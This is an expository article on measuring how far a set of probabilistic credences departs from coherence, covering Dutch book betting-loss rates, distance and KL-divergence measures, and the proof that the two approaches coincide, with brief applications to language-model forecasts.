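# Measuring Probabilistic Incoherence and Recovering the Nearest Coherent Credences

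## Coherent credences and why incoherence needs degrees

A set of probabilities is incoherent when no single probability function fits them all. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6 is incoherent because exactly one of the two is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti made the idea central to the theory of belief in the 1920s and 1930s, with arguments about bets. It raises the practical questions of how incoherent a person's stated probabilities are and which coherent probabilities are closest to them.

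These questions arise in several settings. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, mention forecasters who want to combine several experts' estimates, market makers who want to quote prices that no trader can exploit, and individuals who discover that their beliefs conflict. They also mention large language models, the programs behind chatbots, whose stated opinions can change when a question is reworded slightly.

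### Credences, worlds and coherence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). An event set is the list of propositions whose probabilities someone asks for, and the logical relations among them. A world is one consistent way of making every proposition in the event set true or false.

A probability function is any assignment of numbers to propositions that satisfies three axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives in this form:

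- Non-negativity: P(A) ≥ 0 for every proposition A.
- Normalisation: P(A) = 1 if A is true in every world.
- Finite additivity: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

When there are finitely many worlds, we can define a probability function by giving the worlds non-negative weights that sum to 1. The probability of a proposition is then the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Every probability function arises in this way.

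Credences are coherent when some probability function over the worlds could produce them. A person who has never thought about "warm or rainy", and so has no credence in it, is still coherent if their existing credences extend to a full probability function. This definition suits measurement because any questionnaire covers a short list of propositions and leaves out most of their combinations.

### Three constraints

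Three consequences of the axioms do most of the work in practice.

The probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1. Additivity gives P(A) + P(not A) = P(A or not A) because the two cannot both be true, and normalisation makes the right-hand side 1 because one of them must be.

*Monotonicity.* If A entails B, then B is true in every world where A is, and perhaps in others, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A). Since the last term is at least zero, a claim is never more probable than anything it entails.

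The conjunction "A and B" entails both A and B, so by monotonicity its probability is at most min(P(A), P(B)). Adding P(A) and P(B) double-counts the worlds where both are true, so P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). Since P(A or B) is at most 1, P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. It also cannot be negative, so it lies between max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) and min(P(A), P(B)). If P(A) = 0.8 and P(B) = 0.7, P(A and B) can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7.

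The negation rule is an equation, so the probability of a claim determines the probability of its negation. Monotonicity and the conjunction limits only confine a probability to a range of values.

### The coherent set for two weather claims

Hess and Levine use an event set of three propositions about tomorrow: "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy". Each world is a triple of 0s and 1s that gives their truth values in that order, with 1 for true. Logic rules out four of the eight triples. For example, (1, 1, 0) would make "warm" and "rainy" true but "warm and rainy" false.

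Any coherent assignment is a weighted average of the four remaining triples, where each triple has the weight of its world. The coherent assignments therefore fill the convex hull of the four points, which is the smallest convex set containing them. This hull is called the coherent set, and here it is a tetrahedron inside the unit cube, with a world at each corner.

A tetrahedron has four faces, and each face corresponds to one inequality. The inequalities are easy to find, because in this event set the three credences determine the weight of every world. Writing w, r and b for the credences in "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy" (both):

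| World | Triple | Weight | Weight when w = 0.7, r = 0.1, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm and rainy | (1, 1, 1) | b | 0.3 |
| warm, not rainy | (1, 0, 0) | w − b | 0.4 |
| rainy, not warm | (0, 1, 0) | r − b | −0.2 |
| neither | (0, 0, 0) | 1 − w − r + b | 0.5 |

The credences are coherent exactly when all four worlds' weights are at least zero. Requiring a world's weight to be at least zero gives the inequality for the face opposite that world's corner.

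The last column holds the running example, in which someone gives "warm" 0.7, "rainy" 0.1 and "warm and rainy" 0.3. This violates monotonicity, because "warm and rainy" entails "rainy" but gets the higher number. Equivalently, 0.3 exceeds the conjunction limit of min(0.7, 0.1) = 0.1. The other three inequalities hold. Reproducing these credences would require a weight of −0.2 on the world where it rains and is not warm, and no probability function assigns a negative weight. The point (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) lies outside the tetrahedron, beyond a single face.

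### The Dutch book theorem

Ramsey and de Finetti tied credences to betting. On their approach, an agent with credence q in a proposition regards $q as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise, and will buy or sell the ticket at that price. A Dutch book is a collection of bets that are each fair by the agent's credences but together lose the agent money in every world.

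The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a small example of incoherent credences. An agent has credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in its negation. The agent pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A is false. Exactly one ticket will win, so the agent spends $105 to collect $100 and loses $5 either way.

By the Dutch book theorem, a Dutch book exists against any credences that violate the probability axioms. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that no Dutch book exists against coherent credences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dutch Book Arguments*).

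The geometry of the coherent set explains the theorem. Hess and Levine read each face as a package of bets that cannot lose money in any world. A coherent agent prices such a package at zero or more. Credences outside the coherent set violate this inequality for at least one face, so the agent gives that package a negative price and will pay someone to take it away. In the weather example, the package combines a bet on "rainy" with the opposite side of a bet on "warm and rainy".

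Wolfgang Schwarz gives a short argument for the converse in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. A coherent agent accepts only bets with an expected payoff of zero or more. The expected payoff of a combination of bets is the sum of their separate expected payoffs, so it is also zero or more. A combination that lost money in every world would have a negative expected payoff, so the bets the agent accepts cannot add up to a sure loss.

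The link from credences to prices is the weak point, since it needs several assumptions that real bettors break:

- The agent buys and sells at the same price. In practice a seller collects now and pays out later, which many people prefer to the reverse.
- Bets that are acceptable singly are acceptable together. A person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might risk $2 on either of two bets but refuse to risk the whole $4.
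- Money measures value, so that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last.

An incoherent agent is also open to a sure gain, since a bookmaker could take the other side of every bet. The possibility of a sure loss therefore cannot by itself be what is wrong with incoherence. A better reading places the fault in the agent's valuations: the agent rates each bet as fair although the bets together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this reading as close to Ramsey's own. This reading doesn't require anyone to place a bet, so it can apply to a language model, which has no money to lose. The guaranteed loss, which is the least the agent would lose on the bets whichever world is actual, then measures how badly the valuations conflict.

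### Why a yes-or-no verdict is too coarse

Coherence is all or nothing, and almost everyone fails to achieve it. Credences must satisfy the axioms exactly, and any credence in a logical truth must be 1, however hard the truth is to recognise. Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts*, gives the example of an unproven mathematical theorem, to which most people would understandably assign 0.5. Even rounding can make credences incoherent. If a forecaster gives 0.33 to each of three outcomes, exactly one of which must occur, the credences sum to 0.99 instead of 1. An all-or-nothing test is of little use because it puts this forecaster in the same class as someone who gives 0.9 to all three.

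Critics of the probability axioms draw the stronger conclusion that a standard nobody can meet is not a standard for people at all. Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, replied that an unattainable ideal can still guide imperfect thinkers, provided they can in some sense come closer to it. Zynda compares the ideal to a machinist's specification for a cylinder. No lathe makes a perfect cylinder, but the machinist can still use the specification to tell better parts from worse ones.

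The reply also works only if getting closer to coherence has value even for someone who never reaches it. Staffel distinguishes goods that require full success, such as getting a dream job, from goods that grow with every step towards the ideal, such as knowing a language, and places coherence in the second group.

Boris Babic objects in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) that a ranking of agents by coherence partly reflects luck, because an incoherent agent who revises credences by the standard Bayesian rule may end up more or less coherent depending on which data arrive. This is a reason not to treat a degree of incoherence (a number that is zero for coherent credences and grows as credences move further from coherence) as a measure of how rational someone is. It is a weaker objection to using such a number to describe one set of credences at one time.

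### Comparing parts or comparing numbers

Zynda's own proposal orders credence functions by which parts of them are coherent, without assigning them numbers. One function ranks above another if more of it obeys the probability axioms.

A comparison of coherent parts leaves out how large a clash is. In the weather example, "warm" at 0.7 fits with "rainy" at 0.1 and with "warm and rainy" at 0.3, but "rainy" and "warm and rainy" clash. Lowering the credence in "warm and rainy" from 0.3 to 0.11 shrinks its excess over "rainy" from 0.2 to 0.01. The same pairs still fit and the same pair still clashes, so the comparison doesn't distinguish the two cases.

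Counting the claims on which a forecaster is coherent can even rank the more incoherent forecaster higher. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.5 to each of a hundred unrelated claims and 0.501 to each of their negations. Another is coherent on ninety-nine of the claims but gives 0.9 both to the last claim and to its negation. The second forecaster ranks far ahead by this count, even though its credences in the last claim and its negation exceed 1 by 0.8, while the first forecaster's excesses over all hundred claims total only 0.1.

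Zynda granted that a credence function could be incoherent nearly everywhere while staying numerically close to a probability function, and concluded that "more coherent" has two senses, both worth developing. Staffel objects that people normally want to know how far someone's credences diverge from coherence, and that only numerical closeness measures this. Staffel is surely right when it comes to scoring a questionnaire, since rounding alone can make most parts of a credence function incoherent.

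Staffel aims to measure the *overall* degree of incoherence of a credence function, to which every violation contributes. Suppose one person gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, but 0.5 to a second, unrelated claim and 0.5 to its negation. Another person gives 0.6 to all four. The second person's overall degree of incoherence should be higher because they have two violations rather than one. The two main kinds of numerical measure are guaranteed betting loss, scaled by the size of the bets, and distance from the coherent set. One well-known betting-loss measure does not give the second person a higher degree of incoherence.

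## Measuring incoherence by guaranteed betting loss

A Dutch book turns a conflict between credences into a guaranteed loss of money, so one way to measure incoherence is by the size of that loss. An opponent bets with the agent at the agent's own prices, and the loss is the largest amount the opponent can be certain of winning. That amount has no upper limit unless something restricts the size of the bets, so every measure of this kind includes a rule for scaling the loss.

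### Calculating the guaranteed loss

Suppose the agent has credences q₁, …, qₙ in n propositions. The opponent chooses a stake sᵢ for each proposition, and the agent's payoff from that bet is

sᵢ × (tᵢ − qᵢ)

where tᵢ is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. With a stake of 1, the agent buys a $1 ticket on the proposition for $qᵢ. With a stake of −1, the agent sells the ticket at the same price. A stake of 0 means no bet on that proposition.

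The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a stake for every proposition in the event set.
2. In each world, add up the agent's payoffs.
3. Find the world where the agent does best. If the agent loses money even there, that loss is the guaranteed loss. Otherwise the guaranteed loss is zero.
4. Search for the stakes that make the guaranteed loss as large as possible, within some limit on their size.

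In symbols, the guaranteed loss G for a given choice of stakes is

G = max{0, min over worlds of [s₁(q₁ − t₁) + … + sₙ(qₙ − tₙ)]}

The agent with credence 0.5 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation pays $1.10 for two tickets with a stake of $1 each. Exactly one ticket will win, so the agent loses $0.10 whether the claim is true or false. Unequal stakes are worse for the opponent. If the stake on the negation drops to $0.90, for instance, the agent loses only $0.04 when the claim is true. If it drops far enough, the agent makes money when the claim is true, so there is no Dutch book.

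Doubling both stakes doubles the loss to $0.20, and stakes of $1,000 would raise it to $100. The credences stay the same, so the raw loss cannot be a degree of incoherence. To normalise it, the loss has to be divided by a quantity that grows in proportion to the stakes.

### Rates of incoherence and escrow

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane of Carnegie Mellon University developed a family of normalised measures, which they call rates of incoherence. In *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), they treat each bet as an investment. Each side places in escrow the money it could lose, and the rate is the guaranteed loss divided by the escrow. If the agent buys a $1 ticket for $0.60, the agent's escrow is $0.60 and the opponent's is $0.40. The stake is the sum of the two escrows.

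Dividing the guaranteed loss by the agent's escrow gives the rate of loss, and dividing it by the opponent's escrow gives the rate of profit, which can be different. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models for Degrees of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) works out the rate of profit for three outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. Suppose the agent's credences in them are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, which sum to 1.5, and the agent will buy a ticket that pays $1 if a given outcome occurs at a price equal to its credence. An opponent who sells the agent all three tickets is sure to gain $0.50 and puts $0.40 + $0.30 + $0.80 = $1.50 at risk, a rate of 1/3. An opponent who sells only the first two is sure to gain at least $0.30 with $0.70 at risk, a rate of 3/7. The rate of profit is the higher figure, 3/7, and does not depend on the agent's credence in the third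 outcome. The rate of loss is 1/3, because the agent's guaranteed loss is largest relative to its escrow when it buys all three tickets, losing $0.50 of the $1.50 it pays.

The escrows of several bets can also be combined in different ways. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) lists the conditions that any combination must meet. The combined escrow must depend only on the individual escrows, and not on their order. It must double when they all double, never fall when one of them rises, and never exceed their sum. The rules that meet these conditions range from taking the sum of the escrows to taking the largest one.

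Seidenfeld and colleagues add a neutral version, which counts the whole stake as the escrow and so doesn't depend on either side's point of view. It is better suited to propositions that are true in every world, such as theorems. The sixth decimal digit of π is 2, but someone who hasn't calculated it might give this a credence of 0.1. The opponent buys the ticket for $0.10 and collects $1, so the neutral rate is 0.9. At a credence of 0.99 it would be only 0.01, but the rate of loss is 1 in both cases, because the agent's sure loss is also the most the agent could lose. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, therefore prefer stakes to escrows, and recommend escrow-based measures only for claims that could be true or false.

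### Dividing by the sum of stakes or by the largest stake

Of the two main neutral measures, neutral/sum divides the guaranteed loss by the sum of the stakes' absolute values, and neutral/max divides it by the largest stake. Under each measure, the degree of incoherence is the highest value that any choice of stakes can produce.

Under neutral/sum, the opponent has stakes of $1 in total to spread over the propositions. Under neutral/max, the opponent may stake up to $1 on each proposition. In both cases, the best stakes can be found with a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. The programme maximises L, subject to the agent losing at least L in every world and the stakes staying within their limit.

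For credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a claim and its negation, equal stakes maximize the guaranteed loss relative to the amount staked. Two $1 bets lose $0.10, so incoherence is 0.1/2 = 0.05 under neutral/sum and 0.1/1 = 0.1 under neutral/max.

In the weather example, the agent gives "warm" 0.7, "rainy" 0.1 and "warm and rainy" 0.3. The opponent sells the agent a ticket on "warm and rainy" for $0.30 and buys a ticket on "rainy" from the agent for $0.10, so the agent starts $0.20 down. If it stays dry, neither ticket pays. If it is warm and rainy, both pay $1 and the payments cancel. If it rains without being warm, the agent owes $1 on "rainy", for a total loss of $1.20. The guaranteed loss is therefore $0.20, and the degree of incoherence is 0.1 by neutral/sum and 0.2 by neutral/max. A bet on "warm" would not help the opponent, because the incoherence is between the other two credences.

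So far the two measures differ only by a factor of two. They diverge more seriously when an agent is incoherent in more than one place. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in p, 0.5 in its negation and 0.9 in a tautology, which is a proposition true in every world. There is one Dutch book on p and its negation, and another on the tautology, which the agent will sell for $0.90 although it is certain to pay $1. The opponent can also combine them:

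| Bets, each with a stake of $1 | Guaranteed loss | Divided by sum of stakes | Divided by largest stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and not-p | $0.10 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| tautology | $0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| all three | $0.20 | 0.067 | 0.2 |

The highest value in the neutral/sum column is 0.1, from betting on the tautology alone. Adding the bets on p and its negation would increase the guaranteed loss by $0.10 but also add $2 to the stakes, which would lower the rate. The highest value in the neutral/max column is 0.2, from all three bets together.

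### The swamping problem

The neutral/sum measure gives this agent 0.1 whether or not the credences in p and its negation conflict. In what Staffel calls swamping, the worst conflict fixes the degree of incoherence, and milder conflicts elsewhere have no effect. This happens because combining two separate Dutch books adds their losses and adds their stakes, so the combined ratio of loss to stakes always lies between the two original ratios and can never exceed the higher one.

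The neutral/sum rate likewise does not rise when a person has a second conflict of equal size. Of the two people compared earlier, the one who gives 0.6 to both a claim and its negation has a rate of 0.2/2 = 0.1, and the one who does so for two claims has a rate of 0.4/4 = 0.1. Their neutral/max values are 0.2 and 0.4.

Swamping can also make an improvement look like a deterioration. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in a tautology and 0.58 in each of ten unrelated claims and each of their negations. The agent then makes all ten pairs coherent but lowers the credence in the tautology to 0.89. The neutral/sum rate rises from 0.1 to 0.11, while the neutral/max rate falls from 1.7 to 0.11, which surely describes the change better.

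This is why Staffel prefers neutral/max as a measure of overall incoherence. De Bona and Staffel give the extreme case of an agent with zero credence in a tautology, whose neutral/sum rate is the same whatever their other credences are. Another advantage of neutral/max is that it equals a distance from the credences to the coherent set.

Neutral/sum is still useful to someone who wants to know how bad the worst conflict is. Neutral/max adds up conflicts about unrelated claims, so its users have to take the length of the questionnaire into account. A value of 1 could come from ten pairs of a claim and its negation, each with credences that sum to 1.1, or from a single pair in which both get credence 1. Adding a proposition to the event set can never lower the value, as De Bona and Staffel point out, although an agent can always choose a credence for it that leaves the value unchanged. Scores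 from event sets of different sizes are comparable only after some adjustment, such as dividing by the number of claims.

### Betting loss and good decisions

Staffel also treats a lower betting loss as a practical benefit of moving towards coherence. Konek (2022), in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, objects that susceptibility to Dutch books doesn't measure how well credences guide action. A conspiracy theorist and an outstanding forecaster may both be perfectly coherent, so neither can be Dutch-booked, but the forecaster's credences will lead to much better choices.

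Incoherent credences can even be the better guide. Konek considers a coin that has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. One agent has the coherent credences 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails, and another has the incoherent credences 0.2 and 0.794. They face a choice between two options:

| Option | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Average payoff at the true chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
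| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

Option G has the higher expected payoff for anyone whose credence in heads is below 1/3 or whose credence in tails is above 2/3. The incoherent agent therefore chooses G, whichever of the two credences they use, while the coherent agent chooses F and does worse on average. Whatever the payoffs, the incoherent agent does at least as well as the coherent agent on average, given the true chances, in every choice between two options that depends on the coin.

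Two incoherent agents with the same rate can also differ in how close their credences are to the true chances. Credences of 0.35 in heads and 0.35 in tails have a neutral/sum rate of 0.15, and so do credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.5 in tails. The true chances are 0.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails, so the second pair is the better guide because it is exactly right about heads and closer on tails.

Konek would measure practical value with strictly proper scoring rules instead. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the truth is known, and it is strictly proper if an agent minimises their expected penalty only by stating their real credence. To build such a rule from decisions, Konek takes the option an agent should choose from a pair, given their credence, and calculates how far its payoff falls short of the better payoff in the actual world. Konek proves that the average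 shortfall over all two-option choices, weighted by how likely the agent is to face each one, is a strictly proper scoring rule.

The objection shows that an agent with a lower betting loss need not have more useful credences, but it does not show that betting loss is a bad measure of incoherence. A scoring rule's penalty cannot measure incoherence, because it is higher for the conspiracy theorist than for the forecaster although both are coherent. Calculating that penalty also requires knowing the truth or the chances, whereas calculating betting loss requires only the credences and the logical relations between the propositions. Konek accepts that credences open to a Dutch book are defective, because some coherent credences are certain to guide action better.

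### Declining the bets

An agent can avoid every loss described so far by refusing to bet. A cautious agent might do this, or might accept the first few bets and stop before the Dutch book is complete. There is also no opponent who knows people's credences and can force them to trade.

Whether the agent accepts the bets doesn't affect the measurement, because the calculation doesn't use that information. On a reading close to Ramsey's, the Dutch book only shows an inconsistency in the agent's valuations, which remains even if the agent refuses to trade.

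A refusal does matter if it shows that the stated number was not a price for both buying and selling. Seidenfeld and colleagues allow an agent to name a highest buying price and a separate, higher selling price, and to decline bets in between. If 0.5 for a claim and 0.6 for its negation are only selling prices, an agent who sells both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1, so there is no Dutch book. If they are buying prices, an agent who buys both tickets is certain to lose $0.10. The neutral measures described here assume that each number is a single credence that sets both prices.

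### Credences that change over time

An agent whose credences are coherent at every moment can still face a sure loss because of how those credences change. The standard Bayesian rule for changing credences is conditionalisation, which requires an agent who learns B to set their new credence in A to their old credence in "A and B" divided by their old credence in B.

De Bona and Staffel describe an agent with credence 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B and not A", and 0.8 in B. These are coherent, and conditionalisation would give A a credence of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 on learning B. The agent plans to adopt 0.4 instead. An opponent who knows the plan proceeds as follows:

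- Before anyone knows whether B is true, the opponent sells the agent a $1 ticket on "A and B" for $0.40, and a ticket that pays $0.40 if B is false for $0.08.
- If B proves false, the agent has paid $0.48 and collects $0.40.
- If B proves true, the opponent buys a $1 ticket on A from the agent at the new price of $0.40. The two tickets on A now cancel, and the agent has again paid $0.48 and received $0.40.

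The agent loses $0.08 in every case. The last trade works like a bet on A that both sides call off if B is false, so we can add an updating plan to the original calculation as one more bet. Its payoff is s × (t − q) if B is true and zero otherwise, where q is now the planned credence. With stakes of at most $1, this agent's degree of incoherence is 0.08.

The same calculation applies to agents who are incoherent from the start, for whom conditionalisation has no standard definition. Jane and Clara, two agents in De Bona and Staffel's paper, both give 0.4 to "A and B", 0.4 to "B and not A", 0.9 to B and 0.1 to its negation. B is true exactly when one of the first two propositions is, so both agents are already open to a sure loss of $0.10. Jane plans to give A a credence of 0.5 on learning B, and her maximum sure loss stays at $0.10. Clara plans to give A a credence of 0.3 on learning B, and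 her maximum sure loss rises to $0.23. To guarantee that loss, the opponent sells Clara a ticket for $0.63 that pays $0.70 if B is true, and buys a $1 ticket on "B and not A" from her for $0.40. If B proves true, the opponent also buys a $1 ticket on A from her for $0.30.

De Bona and Staffel call the extra $0.13 Clara's "plan incoherence". They recommend updating plans that add no such loss, and they call this property tolerant conditionalisation. For Jane and Clara, any planned credence from 4/9 to 5/9 has this property. A plan made by dividing one's existing credences in the usual way does not always have it. If the credence in "not B" were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the usual division would still give 0.4/0.9 = 4/9, but adopting that plan would raise the maximum sure loss from $0.10 to about $0.144. Only a plan of exactly 0.5 would avoid the increase. De Bona and Staffel don't regard tolerant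 conditionalisation as a strict requirement, since an agent who discovers the particular error behind the incoherence should correct it.

Babic notes that a single Bayesian update can either increase or reduce an incoherent agent's coherence, depending on the data. Seidenfeld and colleagues have a more reassuring result for the long run. Suppose an agent starts with incoherent credences about an unknown quantity but is coherent about how probable the data are given each of its possible values. If the agent keeps applying Bayes' rule to independent observations, the neutral rate of incoherence almost surely falls to zero and the credences concentrate on the true value.

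*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calculates the largest sure loss for a model that makes predictions and updates on new data. Let D be the total variation distance between the model's current prediction and its expected (average) prediction after the update. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two predictions give to any one event. The largest sure loss, as a fraction of the model's initial wealth, is D/(1 + D).

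Suppose a model assigns rain a probability of 0.6, and assigns equal probabilities to an upcoming report moving this to 0.7 or to 0.3. The average of 0.7 and 0.3 is 0.5, so D is 0.1. Starting with $110, the model buys a $100 ticket on rain for $60. It also sells, for $50, a contract that pays whatever the model's price for such a ticket is after the report. After the report, it sells a second $100 ticket on rain at the new price and uses the proceeds to settle the contract. The two tickets cancel, and the model has lost $10 of its $110, which is 0.1/1.1, or 1/11.

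Larger stakes would increase the loss, but Reason and colleagues require the model's wealth to cover the most it could owe on everything it has sold. Here the model has $100 left after the first two trades and could owe up to $100, so the stakes cannot be larger. This wealth requirement has the same role as the largest stake in neutral/max. The paper proves that no other set of trades can take more from the model.

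D is hard to estimate from a limited number of simulated updates, so Reason and colleagues use a related distance that, in general, gives only a lower bound on the sure loss. Their experiments also bear on Konek's objection. They used models to choose which data to collect next, with formulas that are equivalent when the model is coherent. For every approximate model in the study, the formulas often selected different data, but how much harm this did depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were.

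## Measuring incoherence by distance from the coherent set

We can also measure incoherence without any bets, by finding how far the stated credences would have to move to become coherent. Let q₁, …, qₙ be the stated credences and p₁, …, pₙ a coherent assignment to the same propositions. Once we have chosen a distance d, the degree of incoherence is

I(q) = min over coherent p of d(p, q)

This is zero exactly when the stated credences are already coherent. Everything else depends on the choice of d.

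### Three ordinary distances

Three distances are common in this work:

- Total absolute distance, |p₁ − q₁| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|, adds up the changes to all the credences.
- Euclidean distance, √((p₁ − q₁)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)²), is the straight-line distance between the two points. Squaring makes one large change cost more than several small changes with the same total.
- The largest single change is the biggest of the |pᵢ − qᵢ|. Its minimum is the smallest margin of error that would excuse the credences: if every stated number could be off by that much, they could all have come from one probability function.

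In the weather example, the agent gives "warm" 0.7, "rainy" 0.1 and "warm and rainy" 0.3. To become coherent, the agent has to close the 0.2 gap between the last two, and "warm" can stay at 0.7. The total change is 0.2 whether "rainy" rises to 0.3, "warm and rainy" falls to 0.1, or both move to the same value in between. The Euclidean distance is smallest when both move to 0.2, which gives √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.141. The largest single change is then 0.1.

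Finger (2016), in *Practical Reasoning, Inconsitency and Modelling*, gives an example of incoherence among three credences. Someone assigns 0.5 to one claim, 0.9 to another and 0.25 to their conjunction. The conjunction should get at least 0.5 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.4, so its credence is 0.15 too low. Lowering each claim by 0.05 and raising the conjunction by 0.05 gives 0.45, 0.85 and 0.30, which are coherent. Between the original and adjusted credences, the total absolute distance is 0.15, the Euclidean distance is 0.087 and the largest change is 0.05.

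Both examples follow a pattern that is useful for checking results. If the credences violate a single constraint by v, and k credences enter that constraint with equal weight, the three distances are v, v/√k and v/k, as long as sharing the correction equally doesn't break another constraint. The largest change, v/k, therefore shrinks when more propositions share the violation. If the credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1.2, the largest change is 0.1. If ten outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, have credences of 0.12 each, the sum is again 1.2 but the largest change is 0.02.

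### Binary Kullback–Leibler divergence

The three distances charge the same for a move from 0.50 to 0.51 as for a move from 0.01 to 0.02, although the second move doubles the probability. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, charges more for the second. Its binary form treats each proposition as a separate yes-or-no question:

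f(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The degree of incoherence is the smallest possible sum of f(pᵢ, qᵢ) over all the propositions. Swapping p and q changes the KL divergence, so it is not strictly a distance. Hess and Levine consider both directions and interpret each differently.

A person's surprise at an outcome is ln(1/x), where x is the probability they gave that outcome. If p is the true probability, f(p, q) is how much more surprised a person with credence q will be, on average, than a person who knows p. The measure uses the coherent assignment that minimizes the total extra surprise.

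The transposed form, f(q, p), suits credences that come from data. Suppose one person reports rain on 10 of 100 days and another, using different days, reports warm rain on 30 of 100. Hess and Levine prove that minimising the transposed divergence gives the coherent probabilities under which the reported frequencies were most likely. Rain must be at least as probable as warm rain, and these reports violate that constraint, so the minimisation pools the two records and assigns each event a probability of 40/200 = 0.2. If the first record covered 300 days, with rain on 30, it would get three times the weight of the second, and the pooled figure would be 60/400 = 0.15.

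In the weather example with equal weights, the transposed form moves "rainy" and "warm and rainy" to their ordinary average, 0.2, and the degree of incoherence is 0.065. The form f(p, q) averages their log odds, which gives 0.179 and a degree of incoherence of 0.067. Hess and Levine note that, in general, f(p, q) produces more extreme probabilities and gives more weight to extreme estimates.

Both forms of KL divergence give more weight to errors near 0 and 1. For a claim and its negation whose credences sum to 1 + e, Hess and Levine show that both degrees of incoherence are approximately e²/(4x(1 − x)) when e is small, where x is the corrected credence in the claim. Credences of 0.50 and 0.52 sum to 1.02, as do credences of 0.98 and 0.04, so the three ordinary distances are the same for both pairs. By either form of KL divergence, however, the second pair is nearly nine times as incoherent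 as the first.

Under f(p, q), moving a stated credence of exactly 0 or 1 by any amount makes the distance infinite, so only the other credences can change. For example, f(p, q) corrects credences of 0 in rain and 0.9 in no rain to 0 and 1, while the transposed form corrects them to 0.05 and 0.95. If two stated certainties conflict, as when someone gives 0 to both a claim and its negation, the degree of incoherence under f(p, q) is infinite. Under the transposed form, it is infinite whenever logic requires certainty and the agent is less than certain, even with a credence of 0.999 in a tautology. This makes the transposed form useless for event sets that include logical truths.

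### Why betting loss and distance agree

The betting measures and the distances come from different research communities. Statisticians and philosophers developed measures of guaranteed loss, while computer scientists used distances to deal with databases of probabilistic statements that contradict each other. De Bona and Finger (2015), in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, proved that the main measures of the two kinds coincide:

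- Neutral/sum, the guaranteed loss divided by the sum of the stakes, equals the largest-change distance.
- Neutral/max, the guaranteed loss divided by the largest stake, equals the total absolute distance.

A short proof uses the minimax theorem. Suppose one player picks s to make a quantity large and another picks p to make it small. By the theorem, the result is the same whoever moves first if the quantity is linear in each choice and each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set.

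1. *Fix the scale.* As before, limit the stakes instead of dividing by them: the sizes |sᵢ| may add up to at most 1 for neutral/sum, and each may be at most 1 for neutral/max.
2. *Replace worlds with coherent assignments.* In a world with truth values t₁, …, tₙ, the agent loses s₁(q₁ − t₁) + … + sₙ(qₙ − tₙ). If we put a coherent assignment p in place of the truth values, we get a weighted average of the losses in the different worlds, because p is a weighted average of worlds. An average is never below the smallest of the numbers averaged, and each world is itself a coherent assignment. The guaranteed loss is therefore the minimum, over coherent p, of s₁(q₁ − p₁) + … + sₙ(qₙ − pₙ).
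3. *Swap the order.* The degree of incoherence is the maximum over stakes of this minimum over p. By the minimax theorem, it equals the minimum over p of the maximum over stakes.
4. *Find the best stakes for a fixed p.* If the stakes may add up to 1, the opponent does best by putting everything on the proposition where q and p differ most, which gives the largest |qᵢ − pᵢ|. If each stake may be as large as 1, the opponent stakes 1 on every proposition, in whichever direction makes the term positive, which gives the sum of the |qᵢ − pᵢ|.

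Minimising over p then turns these two quantities into the largest-change distance and the total absolute distance. ∎

The weather example, with a degree of 0.1 by neutral/sum and 0.2 by neutral/max, agrees with the theorem. So does the agent with credence 0.6 in p, 0.5 in its negation and 0.9 in a tautology. One nearest coherent set of credences by largest change is 0.55, 0.45 and 1. The changes are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1. Their total, 0.2, is the neutral/max value, and the largest, 0.1, is the neutral/sum value. The largest-change distance therefore inherits the swamping problem, in which milder conflicts add nothing to the degree set by the worst one.

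In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use the neutral/sum version to score probabilities that language models give for stock returns. In one example, a model gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.0334 too low. An opponent who puts a third of the total stake on each event makes a certain profit of 0.0334/3 = 0.0111. This 0.0111 is also the smallest margin of error that would reconcile the three numbers.

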